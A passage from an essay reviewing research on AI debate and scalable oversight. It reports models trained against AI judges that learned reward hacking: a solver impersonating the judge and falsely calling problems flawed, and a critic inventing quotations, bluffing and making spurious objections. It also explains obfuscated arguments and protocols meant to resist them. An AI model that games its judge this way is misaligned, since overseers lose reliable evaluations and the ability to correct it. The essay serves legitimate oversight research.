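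They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge approved and *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejected. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it approved and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A useless judge could still score well on the simple percentage of correct verdicts. If Alice is right three-quarters of the time, a judge that approves 95% of her solutions at random will be right about 73% of the time, but its MCC will be about zero.

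Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as a sign of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### What the solver learned without an opponent

In condition A, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's scores kept rising even after her accuracy began to decline. She adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

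Her most striking trick was to add comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who took no part in this condition. At 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of solutions, and by 60% they appeared in almost all of them. During training, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of Alice's solutions from late in training was to a problem about a secretary. During the day, the secretary's boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary could type any letters that are left.

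Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Each of letters 1 to 7 then either remains or doesn't, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every set of remaining letters gives 704.

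After reaching 128, Alice's solution continued with imagined reactions, including "Bob can't find flaws" and a prediction of an easy win. The judge approved the solution. The judge's explanation only repeated Alice's mathematics, so we can't tell whether the imagined reactions affected the decision. A person would probably have found them bizarre, but might still have missed the mistake about letter 9.

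When training used only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than her mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that exploits one of these errors earns approval on every problem, and the model is likely to learn it early in training.

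### What the critic changed

With Bob's critiques, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. She no longer used the same tricks, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, her answer assumed a minimum value that no set of positive numbers could produce. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

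Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. The model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain matters less than the stability, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

Some of the stability may have come from slower training, though. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But changes that didn't involve an opponent didn't help. For example, when the judge had to choose between two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

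Bob, the critic, also needed to train, because in preliminary experiments critics that didn't learn alongside Alice brought no improvement. This conflicts with a 2026 result that Kenton and colleagues cite. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several responses instead of training, and found that optimising the critic added little.

Training had a less welcome effect on Bob, who became less willing to concede. Early in training he often conceded under a set of instructions that told him to confirm correct solutions. By the end he rarely did, because he scored only when the judge voted against Alice, and instructions to be honest made no lasting difference.

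Telling Alice to give convincing wrong answers had no lasting effect either. She did so at first, but training gradually led her to solve the problems correctly, which the researchers think was an easier way to win. So training to win doesn't favour deception in particular, and a model may become more honest where honesty helps it win.

These results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. In earlier tests without a limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to favour length, so Bob won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The full team concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. This strongly supports the third premise, at least for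 AI judges, and it comes from researchers who think debate is promising.

### Weaker judges and spurious objections

To see how much the results depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice impersonated the judge as before, with lines such as "The judge is convinced". With a critic, the judge did somewhat better, but Bob now relied mostly on bluffs, which the judge often believed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in bold capitals.

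Letting Alice reply helped further. With the weakened judge, her accuracy in ABA almost matched her accuracy in AB with the normal judge. But her replies also used capitals and accusations, so the verdicts improved even though the arguments were often poor.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't too troubled by this. They plan to discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, and they compare him to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who may argue a case regardless of its merits. They admit that his use of capital letters fell short of this ideal. The comparison works only if the aim is to train a good solver. Someone who wanted to use a debate to learn the answer would have to deal with Bob's made-up claims.

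Wells and colleagues (2026) found more serious hacking in a similar experiment. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise the solutions before a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version, the critic learned to agree at first that a solution seemed right, then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

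The solver could answer most of these problems at the start, which may help explain the result. When a solution is correct, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice made more mistakes, so Bob had more chances to win honestly.

These two experiments agree more than they seem to, because in both the critic learned to exploit the judge when it could. The DeepMind team limited the damage by keeping the critiques short, but they acknowledge that this may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

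### Crude tricks and subtle mistakes

Most of the tricks in these mathematics experiments were crude. People would notice if a solution included a claim of its own success, and they could check an invented quotation against the original. Long answers, a confident tone and emphatic language are familiar ways to impress people too. None of these is the kind of unfamiliar exploit the objection requires.

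This may reflect how weak the judges were. Once a crude trick works nearly every time, a subtler one earns little extra reward in training. Wen and colleagues trained models against imitations of human approval, and those models used selective evidence and faulty causal reasoning, which are harder to spot than capital letters. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, but this is roughly what we would expect if models learned tricks only as subtle as their judges required. If a judge saw through every familiar trick, training could reward only unfamiliar ones.

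The researchers could also describe only the tricks they recognised. An unfamiliar exploit would lower the judge's MCC, but the researchers might attribute the fall to something more obvious in the same solutions. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents. Some of the solutions that the judge wrongly approved could therefore contain an unfamiliar exploit, although the results can be explained without one.

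### AI judges and people

It isn't clear whether people would be harder to exploit than these AI judges. A person who saw a solver impersonate the judge would soon become suspicious, whereas the AI judge never learned from one problem to the next. People also seem less likely to mistake a debater's comments for their own verdict. But people get tired, and few would check pages of algebra as patiently as the AI judge did in some of the debates. The experiment with AI judges and real appeals did not settle a similar question.

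The DeepMind judge and debaters had something like shared cognition, since they were related models with similar designs and training, but this didn't protect the judge. Human judges may be safe from advocates with similar minds mainly because those advocates can't practise on the same judge tens of thousands of times. Kenton and colleagues caution that a gap between people and superhuman systems may cause different kinds of failure, so their results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about human judges.

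They also expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, partly because people can't read millions of words of an AI system's work quickly enough. Human weaknesses would then matter less in each verdict and more in how people design the rules and check the results.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and suggest that strong enough training will lead a model to exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. Every model they trained without an opponent learned to exploit its judge. However, those judges were all fairly weak, and human judges aren't fixed, since they can learn from mistakes they discover.

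## Whether an equally capable opponent cancels the exploit

The objection's fourth premise is that even an equally capable opponent wouldn't reliably cancel an exploit. In Google DeepMind's experiments, training a critic alongside the solver kept the solver from impersonating the judge, but the critic learned to bluff. An opponent can therefore prevent some tricks but introduce new ones.

### Why an opponent might be enough

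Suppose a debater discovers that people tend to believe a claim when certain kinds of facts come just before it, and no human has noticed this. Its opponent is a copy of the same model and has practised on the same judges, so it probably knows the trick too. The opponent also has a strong incentive to expose the trick, since it gains whatever the other debater loses. If exposing the trick doesn't work, the opponent can use it too.

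The exploit may also be easy to explain once someone has found it, as the loop strategy against KataGo was. An opponent could then make it familiar to the judge during the debate.

There is good evidence that an opponent protects people from ordinary one-sided persuasion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether claims about the disease were true. Each person gave a first answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

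Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. When an adviser wrongly disputed a correct first answer, people abandoned it about half the time. People abandoned 12% to 20% of their correct first answers in debates and 27% to 41% in consultancies, depending on how confident they had been.

The opponent helped less when people started out wrong, and they corrected themselves about as often in consultancies as in debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for sceptics, and that smaller advantage could easily be due to chance. So a debater who builds on a mistake the judge already believes may still be hard to answer, as Irving and colleagues feared. Nobody had trained these debaters to exploit their judges, either.

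An opponent's job would be easier if models argued less convincingly for things they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views, kept the questions on which those views were stable, and had the models argue both sides before a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for their own views, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

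A simpler explanation for why a debater's own side won more often is that the judge already agreed with it, since models with similar training may well have similar moral views. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters swapped sides. When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those *against* a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debaters also often abandoned their own views when they could choose a side and a description of the judge suggested that the judge would disagree with them, which is a bad sign for debates in which models choose what to defend.

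### How exposure can fail

An opponent who sees a trick still has to persuade the judge to discount it, and the judge may not understand the explanation. Mock jurors sometimes didn't understand explanations of flaws in expert testimony. If the exploit is unfamiliar, the opponent would have to convince the judge of a psychological effect that no human has reported, and the other debater would deny it. A dishonest debater could also falsely accuse an honest one of using such an exploit, and the judge would have no obvious way to tell which accusation was true.

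*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied when AI judges make use of a critic. The judge saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a stronger model's solution, and the opinion of a critic who was free to agree with the solution. In three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

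In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic claimed that a program would fail on some input, the judge could work through that input. In the other pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. For one of these judges, a small open model from OpenAI, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, which suggests that an opponent can make a judge less careful.

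However, the critics in those two pairings were no better than the judges at spotting errors, so the judges had little to gain from listening to them. With only five pairings, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* can't separate this explanation from the judges' failure to check. A superhuman critic would presumably be much better than a human judge at spotting errors, so the likely obstacle is the judge's ability to check. Giving the debaters more chances to reply may not help much. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also saw rebuttals.

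Some tricks keep working on people who know about them. For example, people still showed hindsight bias after being warned about it. An opponent can counter such a trick only by using it too, so it must also work for the opponent's side. Anchoring does, since either party can name a number. A trick that works only with surprising claims would favour whichever side had the more surprising answer to defend.

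The false side may also have an advantage because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A debater who can choose among the wrong answers can pick the one that best exploits the judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues assume that the liar is at a disadvantage, because a false story has to fit everything the opponent can prove. But that limits a liar only on points that the judge can check.

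### A toy model of two equal persuaders

A simple model shows why equal skill may not be enough. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from real debates. Let *m* be the advantage that the right answer has on its merits. Each debater adds a push, which stands for everything else that moves the judge towards its side. The honest side wins if

*m* + *H* > *D*

where *H* is the honest debater's push and *D* is the dishonest debater's. Suppose the pushes are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and the same spread (standard deviation) *t*. The difference between them then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of *t*√2, so the honest side wins with probability

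Φ(*m* / (*t*√2)).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

The average push doesn't appear in this formula because equal skill cancels it. Two very persuasive debaters therefore do no more harm than two mediocre ones, provided that their effect on the judge varies no more from debate to debate. Equal skill doesn't cancel that variability, so with *m* = 1, the honest side wins 92% of the time if *t* is 0.5, 76% if *t* is 1, and 64% if *t* is 2.

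Stronger debaters might also increase *m* by finding better evidence for the truth. Accuracy depends on the ratio of *m* to *t*, so doubling both would leave it unchanged. We couldn't learn from the studies of lawyers whether *m* keeps pace with *t* as both sides improve.

The model is too pessimistic if debaters can copy each other's tricks during the debate, because their pushes would then be correlated. With a correlation of *c*, the standard deviation of the difference between their pushes falls to *t*√(2(1 − *c*)). At *t* = 2, a correlation of 0.9 would raise the honest side's chance of winning from 64% to 87%.

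The estimate that the honest side has a 76% chance when *m* and *t* are both 1 is too optimistic if the dishonest side can choose which wrong answer to defend. Suppose that wrong answers vary in their appeal to a judge with a standard deviation of 1. The most appealing of 20 wrong answers will on average be about 1.87 above the typical one. Adding 1.87 to the dishonest side's average push cuts the honest side's chance to about 27%.

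A large spread makes any single verdict unreliable, but if the variation is random, much of it should average out over thousands of debates, as Buhl and colleagues expect of judges' random mistakes. A consistent advantage for the false side would remain, and training would reward it.

### What goes wrong in actual debates

Khan and colleagues examined why human judges reached wrong verdicts in disputes about science fiction stories. Most of the errors in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. The main problem seems to have been chance variation in how well the honest side argued, rather than a clever trick by the dishonest side. Confusing arguments contributed to 9% of the wrong verdicts in debates but only 1% in consultancies, so an opponent can also make a case harder to follow.

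Whether stronger debaters would be more erratic is another matter. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared many models as debaters and as judges. They gave each model a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If *J* is the judge's rating and *B* the debaters', the judge should be right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *J*)/400)).

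In most of the question sets the researchers tried, models that were more capable overall were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. Stronger debaters arguing against each other didn't mislead judges more often than weaker ones did. The toy model predicts this if the pushes cancel and the spread stays small, and it is some of the better evidence against the fourth premise. But the researchers only prompted the models to debate, so the stronger ones had no chance to learn what works on a particular judge.

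Engels and colleagues also used these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. At that gap, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They allowed for several stages, with each model that passes oversight helping to oversee a stronger one. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for three other games, such as finding a flaw that another model had hidden in a program.

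Debate leads the other games mostly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Its success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability, so the low figure is probably due more to weak judges than to overpowering debaters.

### Detective stories with manipulated arguments

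The most direct test of rhetorical tricks on human judges is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026), which used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The debaters knew the whole story, but the judge saw only the debate. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal.

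The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a familiar bias, using anchoring, extra length, impressive jargon or logical fallacies. Two versions of each manipulation for each side produced 64 manipulated debates to compare with the four originals. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way.

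Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side therefore did about 17 points better when it used a manipulation than when its opponent did. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, because relatively few people saw each kind.

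This is decent evidence that familiar tricks can sway people even when they hear both sides. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers tested the manipulations on AI judges first and kept the ones that worked, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater would involve a much longer search for tricks that work, which could make the effect larger. The main analysis also treats the verdicts as independent, although they all concern the same four stories.

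The study shows that having an opponent doesn't automatically cancel a manipulation, but it didn't test what happens when the opponent can point the manipulation out. When the researchers rewrote one side of a debate, they left the other side's words unchanged. The opponent was therefore replying to an argument the judge never saw, and had no chance to say that the other side was hiding a weak case behind jargon.

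Noticing the manipulation may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after people had given their verdicts, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. In a better test, the opponent would respond to the manipulated argument in every debate and name the trick in half of them.

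The judges also performed poorly. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. If about equal numbers of people saw each order, overall accuracy was about 52%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their AI judge, which favoured the second speaker when that speaker could reply to the first. Either way, the merits did little to help Liu's judges. A given persuasive advantage changes the most verdicts when the merits have this little influence, so the same tricks might matter less in debates that judges find easier to follow.

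### Flaws that neither debater can find

In all these cases, the opponent could at least have pointed to the flaw. The opponent cannot do this with an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can locate its flaw, although both may know that it has one.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted, because the theory gives him unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which a Bob with realistic computing power can't. Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one.

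Bob knows that Alice must be wrong about at least one range. He would have to factor the number to find out which, and a widely used encryption system depends on that being impractical. If he challenges a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and he loses the debate even though he was right that Alice had made an error.

Obfuscated arguments also appeared when human debaters argued about ordinary physics problems in OpenAI's experiments, so learning to distrust arguments about ranges of factors would not protect a judge from all of them. Honest arguments in those debates could be just as long and just as dependent on every step, so the judge had no easy way to tell them from obfuscated ones.

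A debater can construct an obfuscated argument for a false claim *F* by choosing a statement *A* that seems about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these imply *F*. Exactly one of them is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and a judge who checked 50 of them at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding it.

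Obfuscation can lead a judge to the wrong answer even if the judge evaluates every individual step perfectly, so it doesn't exploit a weakness in the judge and isn't the kind of unfamiliar exploit the objection describes. But it supports the fourth premise more clearly than any experiment on persuasion does, because it shows how an equally capable opponent can recognise a falsehood, want to expose it and still be unable to.

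### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which a flaw that nobody can find counts against whoever made the argument. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob doesn't have to pick out the false one. He estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
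3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something simple enough for the human judge to decide.

Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each an 80% chance of being true and still say that they can't all be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 20 points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by about four points. He can reject her conclusion without finding the flaw, and she earns very little by challenging him.

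Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice while using not much more computing power than she does. But the computing power he needs rises steeply with *q*, the number of subclaims at each step, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by changing one of the definitions.

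That definition concerns stability, which the new rules require of honest arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. If an argument has five steps and all must hold, ρ = 5, because with a 20% chance of error in each step, the argument could always fail at one step or another.

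Fragile arguments are a problem even when they are correct. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 5 and five rounds, that is 1/15,625, which might be hard to detect in training. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is too unstable, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules provide no way to tell such arguments from false ones.

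The result is encouraging for questions where many separate pieces of evidence point the same way. It shows that better debate rules can sometimes solve a problem that an opponent's skill can't. But it covers only flaws that are hard for the debaters to find, and the proof uses the judge's answers as the standard of truth.

### Mistakes by the judge at the last step

In a recursive debate, where the debaters keep splitting a question into smaller ones, people may answer only the simplest questions. This makes their task easier, but it also lets debaters choose which questions they get. Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 simple questions and the judge would get ten of them wrong. If nobody can predict which ten, a debate that ends on one question will run into an error about 1% of the time. A debater who can predict them could hack the judge by steering the debate towards an error every time,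 even though the judge is right about 99% of the questions.

Prover-estimator debate reduces the reward for steering, because Bob can also predict the judge's errors. But it doesn't give him a reason to correct them. In the last round, his reward depends on how close his estimate is to the judge's answer. If he knows that a study is worthless but that the judge will accept it, he does best to give it a high probability. An equally capable opponent then goes along with the judge's mistake instead of cancelling it. The available reward is also largest in the last round, because it grows by a factor of ρ each round.

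The mistake then affects the larger claims that depend on it. One wrong answer can reverse a conclusion that needs every step to hold. If the conclusion needs only a majority of studies, it can survive a few wrong answers, but not if the judge overlooks the same flaw in every study. Stability doesn't solve this, because it concerns subclaims that each have a small chance of being wrong, whereas a judge with a systematic bias gets some of them wrong every time.

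UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that its safety case and the AI company Anthropic's research agenda both treat such errors as a weak point of debate. The post considers how developers might partly address the problem by strengthening the protocol. It separates the rules for skipping steps from the structure of the underlying debate, which includes whether to use counterarguments, when to consult people and how to train those people. Counterarguments could let Bob explain why the study is worthless before the judge decides, although his explanation might still fail for the reasons that exposure fails in ordinary debates.

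Developers could also try to measure judges' errors before training. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal posted on an online forum, suggests using signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish true claims from false ones from how readily they call any claim true. In debate, this would show whether an opponent makes judges more discerning or only makes them more suspicious, as opposing experts sometimes made mock jurors. The proposal also suggests using known cognitive biases to train an adversary that looks for flaws. This adversary could help prepare a debate to withstand anchoring or hindsight bias, but might still miss a bias that nobody has described.

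## Limiting what debaters can put before the judge

Developers might not need to know every bias a judge has if they let debaters show the judge so little that the debaters couldn't exploit any. In theory, developers could split a question until each person sees only a tiny part of it. In practice, experimenters limit the number of words and turns, or require evidence that software can verify.

### Splitting a question into safe pieces

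Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, develops the theoretical idea in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of himself working together on a problem. An attack is a series of messages, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work, that makes one of the copies stop cooperating. Security amplification means organising people into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Christiano hopes to do this by ensuring that no member has to consider anything as complex as the whole question.

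He measures complexity by imagining that someone picks questions at random, with no intention of attacking anyone. If a question *Q* comes up with probability *µ*(*Q*), its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

so strange and specific questions are the most complex. Suppose the group can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one person. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than that, because it has to survive the splitting. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition of complexity and expects a better one to replace it.

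Take the question "Was the Smoot-Hawley tariff a cause of the Great Depression?" The group might split it like this:

1. Ann sees "Was [a] a cause of [b]?" without knowing what the letters stand for. She decides to ask when each of them began.
2. Ben sees "When did the Smoot-Hawley tariff become law?" and answers 1930.
3. Cara sees "When did the Great Depression begin?" and answers 1929.
4. Dev sees "Is 1930 earlier than 1929?" and answers no.

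The group concludes that the tariff didn't cause the Depression. A brilliant essay blaming the tariff would have no effect on Dev, who only compares two years. Ben's question is also simpler than the original, because it could have come from many other questions, such as whether the Spanish flu caused the tariff. Christiano calculates that if every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its source as long as it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions.

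But the group's reasoning is poor. Businesses that expect a tariff may cut back months before it becomes law, and a tariff can deepen a depression that has already begun. Ann might have thought of this if she had known that [a] was a tariff, but Dev had no reason to.

Christiano accepts losses like these. If nobody may see a whole French sentence, he writes, the quality of translation will fall, and after enough splitting the group may have to rely on a dictionary. The dictionary lists both "lawyer" and "avocado" for *avocat*, and only the rest of the sentence shows which is meant. The group could consult a human translator, but relying on outside expertise brings back some of the risk.

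OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* describes a related method in which people demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a log file is suspicious, and then split larger tasks into pieces the AI system has learned to do. But checking each line separately could miss signs of a break-in, such as a thousand failed logins from the same address, because each failed login looks harmless on its own. Someone could ask for a count of failed logins from each address, but only if they already suspected the pattern.

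Splitting also does little to stop a debater from misleading the judge through selective evidence. If every fact in a one-sided case is true, each person who checks only one fact will approve it. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces of evidence combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases.

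### How small the pieces would have to be

A low-bandwidth overseer is someone who sees only such small pieces. The aim is to keep the set of questions this person could be asked small enough for developers to test in advance. They could even record the person's answers in a giant table and replace the person with it.

Christiano estimates that one person writing a test question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. People looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thinks a team could establish whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on that many, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

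These figures are intuitions, and searching for unfamiliar exploits would be harder than searching for sabotage. A tester who fell for an exploit would give a wrong answer and feel sure of it. The team would notice only if it already knew the right answer, which is realistic at least for very simple questions.

### How little a judge must read in theory

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The count includes bits from both the problem and the debate, but not anything the judge leaves unread.

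Their proof uses a procedure called cross-examination. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation with *s* steps, each of which combines two bits into one.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge then reads three more bits, namely Alice's result for the step and the two bits that went into it.

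If the step is "1 and 0" and Alice's result is 1, she has made an error and Bob wins. (If Alice's own final result supports Bob's answer, he points to that instead.) The judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits in total, which is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Nine letters of the alphabet carry about 43 bits of information.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem debate can efficiently solve, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The number their proof guarantees to be enough depends on how many steps the calculation has, so for a million-bit input it can be higher than the roughly 20 bits they say are enough for any problem, however complex. Twenty is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum for a problem whose answer depends on every bit.

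A judge like this would be almost impossible to manipulate. For each kind of step, the three bits can form only eight patterns, so a developer could test the judge on all of them. However, the proof assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly and knows the rule for every step. The verdict depends on a single check that Bob chooses, so he could win by picking a step that the judge gets wrong. People judging real debates would also have to decide things like whether a source is reliable, and no rule gives the right answer.

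The paper covers judges who err up to a third of the time, but those errors come from the judge's random choice of where to look, not from a debater who has learned the judge's weaknesses.

The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, Bob might be unable to find the faulty step, as with obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes this assumption by requiring the honest debater to win with limited computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge may make only a few "oracle queries", ideally the same number however long the question is. An oracle is a source whose answers the theory takes as given, so if a person fills this role, the theory does not account for that person's mistakes.

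The query result is therefore better evidence that debate could save people's time than that it would protect them from manipulation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present it mainly as showing how much human oversight debate needs, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient.

### Word limits and fixed turns

Experimenters have used much looser limits. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per turn for three turns, so a full debate had at most 900 words. They limited length because AI judges favoured long arguments. When they had debaters aim for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often.

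Google DeepMind's training experiments provide the best test of a word limit against debaters that learn to exploit their judge. The limit stopped the critic from winning by length alone, but short bluffs still fooled a weakened judge. AI persuaders also lost their advantage over coached debaters when limited to roughly human speed and length, but this evidence about people is less direct because nobody had trained the AI persuaders to get around the limit.

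The experiment with handwritten digits tested a much tighter limit. Before each move, the liar tried out thousands of continuations on the judge, and it could choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. Cutting the number of revealed pixels from six to four lowered the honest debater's win rate from 88.9% to 85.2%, presumably because it also left the honest debater with less to show.

Requiring the liar to commit to a digit in advance mattered more. Without that requirement, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the four-pixel games, 25 percentage points fewer than with it. This suggests that stopping debaters from changing their story is especially important when the judge sees very little. The judge was a small image classifier, though, and nobody knows whether the same is true of people reading arguments.

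It is less clear how many turns a debate should have. Michael and colleagues note that earlier debates of one or two turns, about the same kind of stories, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their own debates, which lasted until the judge chose to stop, did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that Michael and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the longer debates and partly to the judge's freedom to ask questions. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. In their tests with up to six rounds, extra rounds didn't help AI judges, and the weakest judge became less accurate after the second round.

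These experiments concern how well debates inform judges. They don't show whether limiting the number of turns stops a debater from exploiting a judge, because none compared debaters trained under different limits.

### Verified quotations and time to reflect

Khan and colleagues ran debates in which software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. They also tested limiting debaters to quotations, to their own arguments, or to both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it helped the side with the wrong answer.

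This is some of the best support for the idea that a judge who sees less is safer. But the debaters were choosing the most persuasive of 16 attempts, not training to win. The protection was also incomplete, because AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after the researchers had told them not to. A simple remedy would be to delete those quotations before the judge sees them.

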